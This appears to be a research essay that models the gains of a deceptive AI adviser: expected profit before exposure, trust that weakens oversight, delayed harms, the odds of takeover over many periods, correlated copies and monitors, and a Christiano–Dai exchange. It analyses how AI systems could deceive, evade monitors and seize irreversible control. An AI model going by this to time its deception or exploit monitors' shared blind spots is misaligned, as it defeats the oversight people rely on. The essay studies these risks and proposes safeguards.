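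A deceiver that can pass off its lies as ordinary mistakes may therefore exploit the same reputation several times. In the model, the agency eventually loses its reputation and then fares badly, but only because the public always learns the true risk.

### How much a liar can expect to gain before exposure

Suppose lying brings in a steady gain of g per period, and in each period there is a chance p that somebody exposes the deceiver and ends the gains. The deceiver receives the first gain for certain, the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Its expected total is

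g + g(1 − p) + g(1 − p)² + … = g/p

If exposure also brings a penalty L, the expected total is g/p − L. The deceiver pays the penalty in full because, with a constant p, somebody exposes it sooner or later. (How well people monitor it, prove its lies and recover its gains determines p and L.)

Suppose, for illustration, that lying brings in 0.1 units a month and the monthly chance of exposure is 10%. The deceiver can expect to gain 0.1/0.1 = 1 unit. If it started with one unit of 100, it ends up with about 2%, as if it had doubled its holding in a single fraud. If the chance of exposure is 30%, the expected gain falls to a third of a unit. A penalty of one unit cancels the gain in the first case and makes lying unprofitable in the second. The deceiver's advantage is bounded in both cases, even if the contest never ends.

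The bound gets weaker if the deceiver reinvests. When its gains grow by a fraction r each period, the expected total becomes

g / (1 − (1 + r)(1 − p))

With 5% growth and a 10% chance of exposure, the expected total is about 18g, compared with 10g without growth. The formula holds only while p is above r/(1 + r), which is about 4.8% here. Below that, the expected total has no limit.

An average can also hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose a deceiver starts with one unit of resources, which grows 5% faster than everyone else's each year, but it has a 4.8% chance each year of losing everything. Its expected holding stays at about one unit. After 100 years, though, it has a more than 99% chance of having nothing and a slightly less than 1% chance of having more than half the world's resources.

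### Advisers that people stop questioning

The bound also assumes that the chance of exposure stays the same. There is a good argument that trusted AI advisers will gain authority faster than their errors surface, so that each successful lie makes the next one harder to expose.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this argument about government. Politicians will have sensible reasons to believe an adviser that is nearly always right, and those who insist on checking it will work more slowly and lose ground to those who don't. The AI may also choose what a politician reads, so it can leave out a critic's evidence or summarise it unfairly. Even people who hear a correction often ignore it. The essay's example is how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. Governments are already adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 the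 US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

Trust can also spread from questions people can check to questions they can't. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a hypothetical assistant that reliably gives correct answers about its user's daily life. The user comes to rely on it for advice about everything else, and lets it filter the news. The assistant can keep influencing the user without permanently changing their mind, as long as the user trusts it above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. The finding that an AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within months is therefore less reassuring for an assistant that people consult every day.

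If exposure gets less likely as trust grows, the g/p bound can fail. Suppose the chance of exposure is 10% in the first period and falls by a tenth of its value each period. The deceiver then has about a 36% chance of never being exposed, and its expected gain has no limit.

Errors that take a long time to show cause a similar problem, even if monitors never get worse. A ministry might give its AI adviser control of another 10% of its decisions each quarter, as long as nothing seems to have gone wrong. If the adviser's first harmful decision causes visible damage after six months, the ministry finds out when the AI controls about 20% of its decisions. If the damage takes three years to appear, the AI will already have controlled every decision for six months. The ministry could slow the handover until the results of earlier decisions are in, but Sobel's hostile adviser would behave well until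 then. Slowing down helps most if there is also a limit on how much damage any one decision can do.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, written in the time of GPT-3, gives several reasons for doubt. People evolved under pressure to resist manipulation. Past attempts to develop extreme forms of persuasion, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Newer experiments weaken this case by showing that AI can now out-persuade champion debaters, but they do not show that people keep trusting an adviser after seeing it fail. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded only 21% of people once they had seen the right answers.

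Whether careful people lose to trusting ones also depends on how much checking slows them down. If checking costs a company 2% of its revenue and prevents frauds that would cost 5%, the careful company wins. A second AI can make checking cheaper, though the essay on persuasive AI warns that it might collude with the first or never see the relevant evidence. The essay recommends giving AI systems with conflicting goals the chance to report one another's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government.

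### When the deceiver can no longer be stopped

Suppose a deceiver gains irreversible control if it goes 20 periods without exposure. If the chance of exposure in each period is p, its chance of success is (1 − p)²⁰. This is about 12% when p is 10% and less than 0.1% when p is 30%.

Monitoring therefore helps much more here than the g/p bound suggests. Tripling the chance of exposure cuts the expected gain from ordinary lying to a third, but it makes a takeover about 150 times less likely. Making the deceiver wait longer also helps. At a 10% chance of exposure, requiring it to wait 40 periods instead of 20 reduces its chance of success from 12% to about 1.5%. A government could lengthen the wait by giving AI systems authority only for fixed terms, with an independent review before each renewal.

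Penalties are much less useful. If permanent control is worth 50 units, a 12% chance of it is worth about 6. Even total confiscation will not deter a deceiver that has only one unit to lose. With a 30% chance of exposure, the attempt is worth only 0.04 units, and confiscation is enough to deter it. The majority's threats therefore work only if it is already good at detecting deception.

A 12% chance may sound tolerable until one considers repeated attempts. If ten deceivers each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

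1 − (1 − 0.122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

At a 30% chance of exposure, ten attempts succeed less than 1% of the time in total.

If the attempts come one after another, the majority can learn from the failures. Suppose exposing the first deceiver shows investigators what to look for and raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% for the other nine. The overall chance that one of the ten succeeds then falls from 73% to about 13%. Deceivers can also learn from a failed attempt, so publishing exactly how investigators caught one may help the next.

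### Whether copies of one model fail together

Attempts by ten copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one base model can all fail on the same input.

A forecasting experiment gives some idea of how strong this effect is. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how correlated AI forecasters' errors were, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. Two copies of the same model scored 0.68 on average, and two different models scored 0.40. Ten honest copies had about as much forecasting power as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

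If ten takeover attempts similarly counted as only 1.4 independent ones, the chance of at least one success would be about 17% instead of 73%. Attempts by ten different models would count as about 2.2 independent ones, which gives 25%. The analogy is rough because getting a forecast wrong is not the same as getting caught.

Copies can still do harm when their attempts are correlated. Ten attempts that each have a 12% chance of success produce 1.2 successes on average, whether or not they are independent. If the copies are perfectly correlated, there is an 88% chance that none succeeds and a 12% chance that all ten do. A majority that could survive losing one institution might prefer independent attempts to the risk of losing ten at once.

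Correlated monitors are worse for the majority than correlated deceivers. Suppose three monitors each have a 10% chance of exposing a deceiver in any period. If they work independently, the chance that at least one exposes it in a given period is 27%, and the deceiver has about a 0.2% chance of lasting 20 periods. If all three always miss the same lies, they are no better than one monitor, and the deceiver's chance of lasting that long is 12%.

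*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software security, where one model may write, defend and test a program with the same blind spots each time. It also reports that errors become more correlated across many pairs of models as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Buying monitors from several companies doesn't fully solve the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

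The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of how alike models are can almost disappear depending on which models and questions the analyst includes and what baseline for independence they choose. The baseline matters because two models may both fail a question only because it is hard. General measures of similarity are therefore a poor substitute for a direct test, in which people plant known lies and count how often every monitor misses the same one.

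Similarity could also make the 99-to-1 contest unlikely. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that AI systems will find it easy to cooperate because they will have similar structures or even the same weights. One reply to the post suggests that if AI systems are all about equally aligned, there is little point in thinking about the strategy-stealing assumption, because either nearly all of them are misaligned and humans lose, or nearly all are aligned and humans are fine. An expected misaligned share of 1% might then mean a 1% chance that every system is misaligned. Honesty would make little difference to either outcome, so the contest is worth analysing mainly if different developers produce quite different systems.

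### Christiano and Dai on one-time advantages

Christiano remarked that a one-time advantage leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. He was discussing AI that cares more than humans do about the long run, but the same reasoning can apply to a lie. If a deceptive AI lies to double its share from 1% to 2%, it still has to compete for the other 98%. If honest AI can match its later growth, humans keep that 98% and may recover some of the rest.

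Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could forfeit much of the universe's value, partly because people may be wrong about what they want. After enough thought, they might wish they had given far more weight to the distant future. An AI that respects their present wishes would preserve that mistake, and an unaligned AI could exploit it.

Dai also doubted that the advantage would arise only once, since human values may be inconsistent over time. A person who plans every year to start saving next year falls further behind each time, as does a company that promises after each fraud to check its suppliers but never does. Christiano answered that he too worries about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to mess it up.

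Suppose the value of the future to humans is proportional to their share of it, and a misaligned AI starts with 1%. If deception doubles what the AI takes, humans lose about 1% of what they would otherwise have had. At an f of 2.6, the highest of the estimates from the persuasion experiments, they lose about 1.6%, and at an f of 10 they lose about 8%. Dai is right that "one-time" does not mean unimportant, since even 1% of everything humanity could ever achieve is an enormous amount, but in each of these cases humans keep most of the future.

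A one-time advantage can do much more damage if the misaligned AI starts out larger, as in the earlier example where a tenfold advantage took it from 10% to 53%. The damage is also much greater if a single lie wins permanent control, because the deceiver then needs no further advantage. Christiano's argument is strongest when people can still compete with the deceiver after the lie and take back what it won. His suggestion that a majority could recover some of the advantage by taxing savers assumes that the majority can still collect taxes.
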